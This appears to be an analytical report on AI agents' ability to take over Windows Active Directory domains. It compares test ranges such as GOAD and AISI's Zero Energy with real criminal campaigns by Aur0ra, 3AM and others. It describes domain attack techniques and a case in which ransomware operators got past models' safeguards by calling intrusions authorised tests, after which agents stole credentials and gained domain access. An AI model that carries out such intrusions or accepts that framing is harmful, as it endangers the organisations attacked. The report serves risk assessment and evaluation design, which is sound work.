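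Researchers could measure how much an agent relies on memory of GOAD by building a second version with different names, passwords and attack routes but similar weaknesses. If the agent did much worse on the new version, it probably relied on memory in the original.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The four sets of results come from rather different tests:

| Test | What the agent started with | Version of the lab | Main measures of success |
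|---|---|---|---|
| Happe and Cito, 2025 | A Linux machine on the network and a list of possible usernames | GOAD version 3 | Accounts taken in two hours |
| Happe and Cito, 2026 | A Linux machine on the network | GOAD | Accounts per hour; domains taken |
| Sunkavally, 2025 | A position on the network | A fully updated copy in Amazon's cloud | Time to control the domains and forest |
| dos Santos, 2026 | A domain user's password and a list of the servers | GOAD, with some details that differ from the documentation | Categories covered; time to take three domains |

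An agent's performance depends heavily on whether it starts with a domain account. In 2025, cochise often spent its whole two hours trying to get its first one or two accounts. Dos Santos's agents started with one. Any domain account lets an agent read most of the directory and request tickets to crack, so these agents skipped a stage that had stopped many earlier runs.

An agent could also score badly on coverage despite taking all three domains, if it used only a handful of techniques. Another could demonstrate most of the 14 categories but fail at the last step to a domain controller. The number of domains taken is more useful for judging the risk of an intrusion, especially if the agent started without an account.

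NodeZero took 14 minutes and NeuroSploit with GPT-6 Astra took 118, but comparing these times can be misleading. NeuroSploit was also documenting as many kinds of weakness as it could and checking each finding, and the two ran on different versions of the lab. Both factors may explain some of the difference.

Neither Horizon3.ai nor dos Santos reports timing people on the same copy of the lab with the same starting information as the agents, so neither result can be compared with a measured human score. Horizon3.ai says an expert would take 12 to 16 hours. Dos Santos estimates 8 to 16 hours for a junior tester and calls his comparison illustrative.

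Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. Opus 4.7 cost about 12 times as much per hour as Gemini 3 Flash, and this difference is probably real because both attacked the same kind of lab through the same harness. The two took all three domains equally often. The ranking of the nine models in NeuroSploit is less certain. Only 16 minutes separate the five fastest, and with three runs per model, a few unlucky errors could change their order.

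## How have AI agents performed in other networks that include Windows machines?

In late 2026, two OpenAI models took over a Windows domain in every run they completed. The UK AI Security Institute had built the domain to withstand attack. This is stronger evidence than any result from Game of Active Directory (GOAD), because GOAD is full of deliberate weaknesses and has public solutions. Other tests on networks with Windows machines are harder to interpret, because an agent can score well without taking over a domain or fail before reaching one.

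### Networks that nobody defends

The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

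A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be due to chance. Results on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, are a better sign of progress. The newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts there, while the older version got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers and never finished.

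Neither post mentions Windows or Active Directory. Taking over the "full network" may well have meant taking over a domain, but the posts don't give enough detail to confirm this. The agents started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

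More detail is available about the machines in two commercial labs, P.O.O. and Dante, both run by Hack The Box. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both. Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software, and others work at CYBER RANGES, which sells practice networks. Neither lab had defenders, because Hack The Box does not let customers install their own software on its machines.

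P.O.O. has only two machines, both running Windows, and one is a domain controller. The player has to break into the outer machine and eventually take over the domain. Claude Opus 4.5 collected all five flags in 77 minutes, which is clear evidence that it could take over a very small domain. However, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report only the best run for each set-up, so the result does not show how often the model would succeed.

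Dante is a larger network that mixes Linux and Windows machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say it has 15 machines, but they list eight running Linux, five running Windows, a firewall and two domain controllers, which makes 16. Between a third and a half of the machines therefore run Windows. Dante's 27 flags cover flawed websites, reused passwords, privilege escalation on Linux and Windows, and attacks on Active Directory.

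Claude Opus 4.6 collected 14 of Dante's flags in about eight hours. Opus 4.5 collected eight at best, and Alias Robotics' own small model, alias2-mini, collected one. The flag count does not show whether an agent took over a domain, because a flag on a Linux web server counts as much as one on a domain controller. An agent could therefore collect half of the flags and still be poor at attacking Windows.

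One run with Opus 4.6 reached 19 flags, but the agent had found published solutions online, and the team accepted only 14 of the flags. An agent with internet access can look up a walkthrough it has not memorised.

The lab caused some of the low scores. Eight of the ten single-agent Opus 4.5 runs captured at most one flag because the connection dropped or a tool froze.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network with three forests

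Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route, unlike The Last Ones. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

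*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) has the fullest description of the network's Windows systems outside the institute's technical report. The network has three Active Directory forests, for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Zorz does not give the number of machines or the share that run Windows.

Several of its defences address attacks that work in GOAD:

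- The forests are separate, so an intruder who takes the corporate one does not automatically control the research one.
- Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work. At Larch, this would have stopped Omar from leaving his domain administrator credentials in the memory of Dana's computer.
- Machines sign or encrypt internal traffic, which blocks many relay attacks.
- Endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine, runs automatically.

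Each agent started on a Linux virtual machine with access to the network but no domain account. Its goal was to control the Windows systems in the research domain, which it had to prove by recovering the password hash of that domain's built-in Administrator account. Success therefore required compromising the domain. The institute gave the agents no hints about how to do this.

The table combines results from Zorz and from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

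| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

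These agents succeeded in all twelve runs, making them much more consistent than the ones that took all three GOAD domains in three of five runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but not with one below 50%.

The agents designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen agents work this way in its ranges before. Zorz reports that this work drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. In GOAD, by contrast, an agent can make considerable progress by recognising well-known weaknesses.

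Memorisation is also a much less likely explanation here, because the models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it, when there were no walkthroughs. Nobody had planted a route for a walkthrough to describe, either.

The range took five months to design, build and secure, but the institute could then run it many times. Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Even if six of the twelve runs had been as short as the fastest one, running them one after another would have taken more than four days, so the institute must have had at least two copies of the network running at once.

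### How Zero Energy differed from a real company

A mistake in the range's router let the agents make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected services and domain controllers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. This in effect turned the exercise into an assumed-breach test, so the results reveal little about whether the models could have broken in from outside. They are still good evidence about taking over a domain, because the mistake did not give the agents a password or an account. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test starting from outside and from inside the network separately.

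The institute also had to switch off Credential Guard, which uses a hypervisor inside Windows to isolate some credentials from the rest of the system. Windows in a range already runs on a hypervisor, and the institute found that running one inside another did not work well. The range therefore lacked a defence that a physical office computer could have had. How much this helped the agents depends on whether they needed to steal credentials from memory.

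The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The endpoint protection could block some actions by itself, but no person or AI agent investigated alerts or responded to the attack. The range therefore does not show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access once someone noticed them.

The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own servers. It had no cloud login services, no real users, and none of the forgotten accounts and old software that build up over the years. This could have made the test easier, because the agents had less to search through, or harder, because they had nobody to deceive and fewer old mistakes to exploit.

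The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and it used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. A member of the public who gave the released model the same task should meet refusals and other restrictions, so the results measure what the model can do if someone removes or gets around them. Thesis9 adds that the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a larger budget or human help might improve them.

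The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that people spent five months building the range, not completing it, though some news reports compare those months with the run's time.

### Adding AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues studied what happens when a network is actively defended during an attack. They gave a second AI agent a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools. This defender could block addresses, stop suspicious programs, change passwords and isolate machines while the attacker worked.

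The first tests used MHBench, an open-source collection of networks with up to 30 virtual machines. Without a defender, Opus 4.6 captured all six flags in a small network and 20 of 30 in a large one. Against a defender with full access to every machine, Opus 4.6 captured no flags in either network.

MHBench uses virtual machines, so it could include Windows. But every weakness that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe in these two networks is on Linux, so the results do not measure attacks on an Active Directory domain.

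In the large network, the defenders also blocked so much traffic that no server was reachable. If Omar did this at Larch, neither an intruder nor Dana could reach the file server. A fairer test would also check that the company could still work, as the two-sided tasks in CAIBench do.

The team then used two networks from CYBER RANGES that do contain domains. The first imitates a technology company and has about 20 machines, including a domain controller and three Windows 10 workstations. Its domain has 22 user accounts. The second imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own Active Directory forest, and has about 15 machines. Neither network's description gives the exact share of machines that run Windows.

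An agent attacking alone could take over both networks. It needed about four hours for the company's network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, for the two organisations' network. A defender using Opus 4.6 reduced the number of machines the attacker took over in the company's network by 45% and kept it out of the two organisations' network.

### How many enterprise runs took the domain

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (June 2026) used the same two networks for a larger experiment in *Synthetic APTs*. They told Opus 4.6 to imitate five known hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. Each imitation attacked each network twice, once against a defender using Opus 4.6 and once against one using alias2-mini, for 20 runs in total. The defender always had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

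The team mainly wanted to know whether investigators could still identify a group by its methods if every group used the same AI. But the runs are also some of the only evidence on how agents perform against a defended Windows domain.

Balassone and colleagues define a compromise as either gaining domain-level rights or taking control of three or more machines, so an agent could qualify without controlling the domain. They count all ten runs on the company network as compromises. In one place they describe all ten as domain compromises, but their results for the individual runs are more mixed.

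| Defender | Runs counted as compromises | Runs in which the agent took the domain | Machines taken per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 to 8 |
| alias2-mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 to 12 |

The domain takeovers in the last row are inferred from what the agents did, such as copying password data from the domain controller. In one run against Opus 4.6, the attacker took only the two firewalls, which does not meet the team's own definition.

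In at least two of the three runs where the domain survived, the defender had changed its passwords before the attack began. In one of these, it also changed the password of krbtgt, the account whose key protects the domain's tickets. In one of the two defeats, the defender's own security script left a readable password in a temporary folder, and the attacker found it. In the other, the attacker took control of Velociraptor, a program that defenders use to monitor and manage their machines, which still had a password from when the range was built. This gave the attacker full control of every machine Velociraptor monitored. The attacker took over the whole domain in 84 minutes without the defender noticing.

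Attackers took over Velociraptor, a management program, in eight of the ten runs on this network. Its poor protection is not a weakness in Active Directory. An agent can take a real Windows domain mostly by finding a password elsewhere, as real intruders also do, so domain compromise alone does not show how well it handles tickets, delegation or certificate templates.

The agents also used some of the domain techniques. They reused stolen password hashes, and individual agents tried Kerberoasting or relaying logins. The agent that tried relaying was the one that never got past the firewalls.

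None of the agents made much effort to hide. Defenders usually noticed them because of network scans and repeated password guesses, from eight minutes to more than two hours into the attack. In three of the 20 runs, the defender never noticed the attack. The defenders also caused problems for themselves, and some locked themselves out of the machines they were protecting.

Five runs per defender are too few to say how much better Opus 4.6 is at defending a domain. A language model wrote the first report on each run from the logs, and a person checked it. Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES have a commercial interest in showing that attackers and defenders like these are worth testing.

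### Agents that never reached the domain

On the network with two organisations, the attackers did far worse. They took no machines in nine of the ten runs, and in the tenth they took two after the defender's session had ended. Firewalls and separated network segments held most of them at the outer mail servers, even when they made more than 80,000 password guesses.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout alone decided who won. The layout probably mattered a great deal, but these attackers had less than six hours, and an agent facing no defender had needed about 48 hours to take over the same network. The team argues that more time would not have helped, because the agents had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans, but it did not test this with longer runs.

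The failures also provide almost no evidence of how well agents can attack Windows. Both organisations had a domain, but hardly any of the agents got far enough to attack one, so being good at Active Directory would not have improved an agent's score.

These ranges are all small compared with a large organisation's network. The ARTEMIS system, however, has worked on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, where according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues it outperformed nine of ten human participants. A live network has the real users and accumulated clutter that Zero Energy lacked, and comparing an agent with people on the same network is more useful than estimating how long people would take. But outperforming most human participants does not by itself show that an agent took over a domain.

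### What each test shows about domains

| Test | Windows in the network | Domain needed to succeed? | Defences | Result | Evidence about domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Not mentioned in the institute's two posts | Unclear | None | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | Unclear |
| P.O.O. | Both machines | Yes | None | Opus 4.5: all five flags in its best run | Can take a tiny domain |
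| Dante | Between a third and a half of 15 machines | Not for most flags | None | Opus 4.6: 14 of 27 flags | Weak, because flags on Linux count equally |
| Zero Energy | Three forests; Zorz gives no machine count | Yes | Hardened, with automatic protection but no responders | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none | Strong for a hardened domain, starting from inside |
| MHBench, two networks with defenders | None described | No | AI defenders | Opus 4.6: no flags against the strongest defence | None |
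| CYBER RANGES company network, June 2026 | At least 4 of about 20 machines | No | AI defender and monitoring | Opus 4.6: domain taken in about 7 of 10 runs | Can take a defended domain, often through a weak management program |
| CYBER RANGES network with two organisations, June 2026 | Two forests; exact share not given | No | AI defender, monitoring and separated segments | Opus 4.6: no machines in 9 of 10 runs | Very little, because agents rarely got near a domain |
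| ARTEMIS | Share not given by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | No | A live university network | Outperformed 9 of 10 people | Unclear |

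## What does a claim of enterprise intrusion mean if no Windows domain was tested?

Tests that use only Linux containers can show that an AI agent breaks into servers and, in the better tests, moves between them. They don't show whether the agent could take over a company's Windows domain, even if the result is described as "enterprise intrusion". The agent might do worse against a domain than it did in the containers, because container networks lack many of the defences around a domain. It might also do better, because many domain attacks need only a configuration mistake and a well-known tool. In 2026, criminals' agents gained high-level access to domains in some real companies, but people had broken in first and told the agents what to look for.

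### Six parts of an intrusion

"Enterprise intrusion" has no fixed meaning, so it helps to break it into parts. Suppose someone wants to encrypt every machine at Larch Supplies. The table lists the steps they would need to take and whether a network of Linux containers can test each one.

| Part of the claim | What it would mean at Larch | Can Linux containers test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Getting into any machine from outside | Partly: flawed websites and exposed services, but not Dana opening a malicious file on a Windows workstation |
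| Control of one machine | Becoming administrator of the file server | Yes on Linux, no on Windows |
| Movement between machines | Using the file server to reach a workstation | Yes, with reused passwords and similar weaknesses, but not through Windows' own remote administration |
| Theft and reuse of domain identities | Taking Omar's ticket or password hash from Dana's workstation | No, or partly if the builder adds a Samba domain |
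| Domain compromise | Gaining the same rights as Omar's administrator account | No, or only an approximation with Samba |
| Doing all this under defence | Avoiding lockouts, antivirus software and anyone who reads the alerts | Partly: monitoring and AI defenders, but no Windows endpoint protection |

A test with a real Windows domain can also leave gaps. GOAD results, for example, cover the middle of the table but not the foothold or most of the defence.

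### A container benchmark in the grid

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) shows how much a careful container test can cover. The researchers chose 120 targets at random from Vulhub, which they describe as "a community-maintained collection of containerized vulnerable environments". They scored agents by milestones, including finding the machines and services on a network and "successful lateral movement". They also say that several older toolkits "cannot perform end-to-end automated pentesting" because the toolkits cannot plan.

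The targets are much smaller than a whole company, though a reader could easily take "end-to-end" to mean an attack on one. A typical Vulhub environment holds one vulnerable program and perhaps a database that the program needs.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence about gaining a foothold through exposed software and controlling a Linux machine. It is weaker evidence about movement between machines, because it has hardly any network to move through. It provides no evidence about domain identities or domain compromise, because Vulhub's Linux images cannot host a Windows domain. Vulhub also does not supply defenders.

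Within those limits, the design has strengths. The researchers disguised the images so that the system under test would not recognise them as Vulhub challenges, and they left out competition tasks with many published solutions. But the result becomes misleading when someone else shortens it to "AI can carry out a full penetration test".

*Hackers or Hallucinators?*, an April 2026 review of AI penetration testing, rates GOAD, a test network of several machines, as closer to a real company's Active Directory than single-machine or container tests. However, it concludes that networks of this kind are "not yet suitable to directly support conclusions" about large real ones, because they are too small, too simple and too static. UK AISI later published its Zero Energy results, which answer part of the objection about simplicity.

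### What four untested steps do to the odds

Suppose an agent needs twelve steps to take over a company. Researchers have tested eight of them in containers, and the agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If success at one step does not change the odds at another, the agent completes all eight about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

The other four steps require a domain, and nobody has tested them. If the agent succeeds at each of them half the time, it completes all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and the whole attack succeeds only about 4% of the time. If it succeeds at each domain step 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 54% of the time. The container results are the same in both cases, so they can't show which success rate is closer to the truth.

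The independence assumption is doubtful because an agent can often try again or find another route. Success at several steps can also depend on the same thing, such as whether the company left a usable mistake in its directory. The table shows how much the assumption matters.

| Assumption about the four domain steps | Chance of completing those four | Chance of completing all twelve |
|---|---|---|
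| 50% each, independent, one attempt | 6% | 4% |
| 50% per attempt, with two independent attempts at each step | 32% | 21% |
| 50% each, but the four succeed or fail together | 50% | 33% |
| 95% each, independent, one attempt | 81% | 54% |

Dependence between steps can also lower the odds. A noisy scan at step two might lead a defender to block the agent at step nine, even though the scan counted as a success. According to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), agents must keep a coherent strategy over many steps and decide when to switch routes, which strains current models. An agent that does each step well from a clean start may still lose track of a password it found hours earlier, as cochise did in 2025.

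Long attacks also require more reliability than single-step scores might suggest. To complete twelve independent steps 95% of the time, an agent would have to succeed at each one about 99.6% of the time. Running the whole attack measures the overall success rate directly, which is one reason GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs on Zero Energy are informative.

### Criminals' agents in Windows networks

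In his February 2025 talk, Ghanem said that people were seeing few, if any, real-world attacks by AI agents. He also said that testers would benefit from a cheap way to learn where real attackers get stuck. By the autumn of 2026, security companies had described several attacks by AI agents, and one group had left some of its records on an exposed server.

The clearest evidence on Windows domains comes from the ransomware group Aur0ra, also spelled Aurora. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos recovered files from the group's use of Cursor, an AI coding assistant. The criminals gave their agents remote-access logins, targets and goals. The agents then mapped the network and its Active Directory, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved between machines with little further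 direction.

Sophos reports that the agents gained "domain management access" in some networks, and that three of those victims later appeared on the group's leak site. People still broke in at the start and deployed the ransomware at the end. To get past the models' safeguards, they described the intrusions as authorised tests.

The security company Gambit studied the group's use of Claude Sonnet in Cursor against ten victims in April and May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the operators sometimes gave the agent only a goal, such as finding out what rights a user had, and sometimes named the tool or supplied an attack plan. The agent tried relay and certificate attacks, among others. Most commands failed at first. After revisions, some worked, while others produced only a report of what the agent had tried.

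OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* compares the agent to a junior intruder with a senior engineer on call. The comparison seems fair based on the records, though a newer model might need less help.

The number of companies the group's agents attacked is unclear. OODA Loop cites a Reuters count of at least seven confirmed breaches, while CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* describes one affiliate active against more than twenty organisations between April and July. The counts cover different periods and may use different definitions of a victim. Markovic says Gambit and CloudSEK apparently used the same exposed directory, so their reports are not independent confirmations. None of the reports gives the share of attempts in which an agent took control of a domain.

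An attack on schools in the United Kingdom is much less certain. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) describes an investigation by the security company Bitdefender. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into one school, then created trusts between separate Active Directory domains to reach others. The attacker tested the new trusts and restarted a Windows service that maintains the secure channel between domains.

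Bitdefender could see the commands but not the machine that sent them. Baciu infers that a language model wrote some of them, partly because one call to a backup program used a port and login method that did not match the manual. The timing also looked unusual, because each of nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. New tasks took minutes to begin. Baciu reads this as a person choosing the tasks and a model handling the retries.

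This is plausible, but it doesn't establish that an agent was working alone. Baciu says a person could have been copying text between a model and the school's network. The speed of the retries doesn't rule this out. In a separate set of campaigns, the security company Palo Alto Networks measured a median gap between commands of 23.9 seconds when people were in control and 1.4 seconds when agents were. The 3AM retries were slower than both. Baciu's argument relies more on the steady delay than on speed.

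The faster measurements come from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, which tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes agents that worked on several platforms with standard tools. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the findings. In every campaign, the intruders first planted a web shell, a small program that let them run commands through a website. A person then set the goals, and an agent did most of the work inside.

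In one campaign, an agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows one. Within two minutes it began planting web shells there, and over the next 26 minutes it put them in more than 40 places. This shows that an agent can move from Linux to Windows in a real network. But access to one Windows server falls far short of control of a domain, and Faisal does not report that any of these agents gained that control.

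Google's evidence concerns cloud systems more than domains. In a case from the second quarter of 2026, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and built a team of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own errors without an operator. CyberInsider reports that Google drew on incident investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant and its own tracking of attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published in October, gives advice on stopping intruders who use automated penetration-testing software.

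| Case | What people did | What agents did | Basis for attributing work to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aur0ra | Broke in, supplied access and goals, deployed ransomware | Mapped domains, found passwords, moved between machines, gained domain management access in some networks | Recovered instructions and records from Cursor |
| 3AM | Probably chose the tasks | Probably wrote and revised commands, including some for the domain trusts | Inferred from timing and the style of the commands |
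| Unit 42's campaigns, July to September | Broke in, set goals, made strategic choices | Explored networks, stole credentials, gained privileges, moved between machines | Inferred from speed, and from headings and reasoning notes in scripts |
| Google's cloud case | Broke in, assembled the agents | Scanned for and stole credentials, fixed errors | Incident investigation |

These cases show what agents have done, but they are poor evidence of how often agents succeed. Investigators mostly hear about attacks that caused harm or left records, and the companies that publish these cases sell protection against such attacks. For one case, IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports that an attacker used agents and manual work to try to exploit more than 460 targets, and that Unit 42 could confirm success against only three. There may have been successes it could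 not confirm, and the count is of break-ins, not domain takeovers.

### Why a container score may be too high

A container network usually has no account lockouts, so an agent tested in one can guess passwords indefinitely and has no reason to show restraint. In a real domain, an Aur0ra operator told an agent, "Don't try brute-forcing domain administrator accounts anymore", and asked for quieter methods. This is only one instruction, but it suggests that the agent had not shown enough restraint by itself.

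Container-based tests also lack Windows endpoint protection, which the Aur0ra group worked hard to evade. According to Markovic, Sophos has high confidence that the group used AI to test whether its tools could get past such software. In a separate account of criminals' development work, Sophos describes agents helping to write, test and revise tools for working unnoticed inside a victim's network. Black Hills Information Security's *Introducing the Aur0ra ransomware group* reports that, in one attack, the intruder switched off several parts of Windows Defender in the minutes before launching the ransomware. The intruder did this last stage by hand.

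Few attackers would spend time on this if the protection made no difference. An agent trained and tested only on bare Linux servers might use tools that a Windows workstation blocks at once. But the group did get past the defences in some networks, so an agent and its operators can sometimes overcome endpoint protection.

Container networks also tend to lack the identity controls that a well-run company uses. Larch might require a physical security key for remote logins, which would make a stolen password much less useful. Sophos says that phishing-resistant authentication, prompt patching and a quick response to alerts still work against attackers with AI.

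Gambit's finding that most commands failed at first also supports caution. It is direct evidence that an agent struggled in real company networks, including with attacks that ordinary container tests don't include. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already an older model by late 2026, so the finding is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

### Why a container score may be too low

Many container tasks ask an agent to find and exploit a flaw in a program it has never seen. An intruder in a domain may only have to notice that the helpdesk can reset a powerful account's password. The directory is designed for looking up users and groups, and people have documented the common mistakes in setting up domains for years. An agent could therefore fail a hard container task and still take over a badly maintained domain.

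The 3AM attack fits this pattern. Apart from the program that encrypted files, the intruder relied on tools that come with Windows and a few public ones, and Baciu found nothing new among them. In an earlier analysis of about 700,000 security incidents, Bitdefender found that 84% of high-severity attacks used programs already on the victim's machines. Language models are likely to learn how to use ordinary tools from public documentation.

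Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and systemic failures, and does not consider AI their direct cause. This supports the idea that an agent rarely needs a new exploit. But people carried out most of those intrusions, so the finding does not show that an agent can find and use such failures.

The results from GOAD and Zero Energy are better evidence for that. They suggest that a 50% success rate at each domain step is too pessimistic for the strongest models, at least when the agent starts inside the network and nobody responds to alarms. They don't justify the same confidence when people are defending the network.

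The two kinds of error can occur in the same agent. It might be good at finding mistakes in a directory but set off so many alarms that defenders remove it before it can exploit those mistakes. Researchers can't tell from a container score which effect is larger. They could measure this by testing the same model and harness on two networks of similar size, one in Linux containers and one with a Windows domain, then repeating the Windows test with lockouts and responders active.

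### Companies that depend on Linux and the cloud

Windows domains matter more to some organisations than to others. A software company might run its products in Linux containers, give staff laptops that belong to no domain, and use a cloud service to check logins. A container test closely resembles this company's servers. Adding a Windows domain would make the test less like the company, and the money for licences and snapshots might be better spent on testing the systems it uses.

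*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that companies increasingly build their systems from services that communicate through APIs, the interfaces that let one program use another. Recent attacks have moved through these connections. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransom attack that Unit 42 investigated. The attacker got into a company's systems through a public API. AI agents mapped the internal services, searched the source code, took powerful credentials and started unauthorised runs of the system that builds the company's software. They also obtained master keys to the company's cloud AI infrastructure.

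The attack took less than ten hours, while Unit 42 thinks human teams would need roughly two weeks. The attacker had no newly discovered software flaw. The investigators saw parallel calls to several models and files that passed information between agents, and they judged with high confidence that AI had written some of the scripts. The claim about specialised attack agents comes partly from what the attacker told Unit 42 during negotiations. The attacker had reasons to exaggerate, but the files support the general account.

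Attackers also target governments' Linux systems. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes an operation that used custom malware, web shells and advanced credential theft. A test range needs Linux to cover attacks like this and Windows to cover Aur0ra's work in domains.

These cases weaken any rule that an enterprise test must contain Active Directory, but they do not make every container network a good model of a cloud company. Cloud companies also have central identities, such as roles and keys that control which programs may read which data. In one campaign that Faisal summarises, an agent found that a server had a role in Amazon's cloud. It failed to get the role's credentials from the older version of an internal Amazon service but got them from the newer one. It then surveyed 20 cloud services in eight regions and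 looked for payment data.

A handful of Linux containers with no cloud accounts could not test this. For such a company, the grid's two domain rows should be replaced with rows for theft of cloud identities and control of the cloud account. Researchers would have to include a real or imitation cloud identity service, for the same reason that a test of Larch needs a domain controller.

Many companies use both a domain and cloud services, and a test of only one would miss any route between them. A container result can still represent a company's web servers, but researchers should limit their claims to those servers unless they also test the identities that connect the company's other systems.

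### What a report should disclose

The word "enterprise" is less useful to a reader than a description of the network. A report should include at least the following:

- **The target machines.** Researchers should list each machine's operating system and role, and separate the targets from the agent's own computer. In *PentestJudge* (2025), for example, the agent works from a Linux container but attacks GOAD, so the word "Docker" in a description does not settle whether the test had a domain.
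- **The identity system.** If there is a domain, the report should give the number of controllers, member computers and forests, and state whether the range contains certificate services and trusts. If there is none, it should say so beside the main result, not only in an appendix.
- **Where the agent started.** The report should mention any login, map of the network or list of usernames that the agent received, as well as hints, human help during the run and access to the internet.
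- **How far each run got.** A single percentage can hide whether all the failures came at the same step. Ghanem suggests scoring an agent at checkpoints, and using automatic graders to find common bottlenecks when there are hundreds or thousands of runs. The parts of the grid could serve as checkpoints. Researchers should count every run, including those that failed because a connection dropped, and list those technical failures separately.
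- **The defences and what they did.** It matters whether endpoint protection blocked actions or only recorded them, how many wrong passwords locked an account, and whether anyone responded. *PentestJudge* treats stealth and the stability of the system as requirements alongside reaching the goal.
- **What the agent may have seen before.** Researchers should say whether solutions were public and how they checked for memorised or downloaded answers.
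- **The model and its harness.** A reader needs the exact version, the time and money allowed for each run, and whether the developer had switched off its safeguards.

A container result could then be described well in a few sentences, as in this fictional example: "The agent started outside a network of 12 Linux containers. In 20 runs, it gained a foothold 18 times and reached a second machine 11 times. The network had no Windows machines, no domain and no defenders." Larch could use this result to decide how urgently to repair its website, but it would need another test to learn whether an agent could take over Omar's account.
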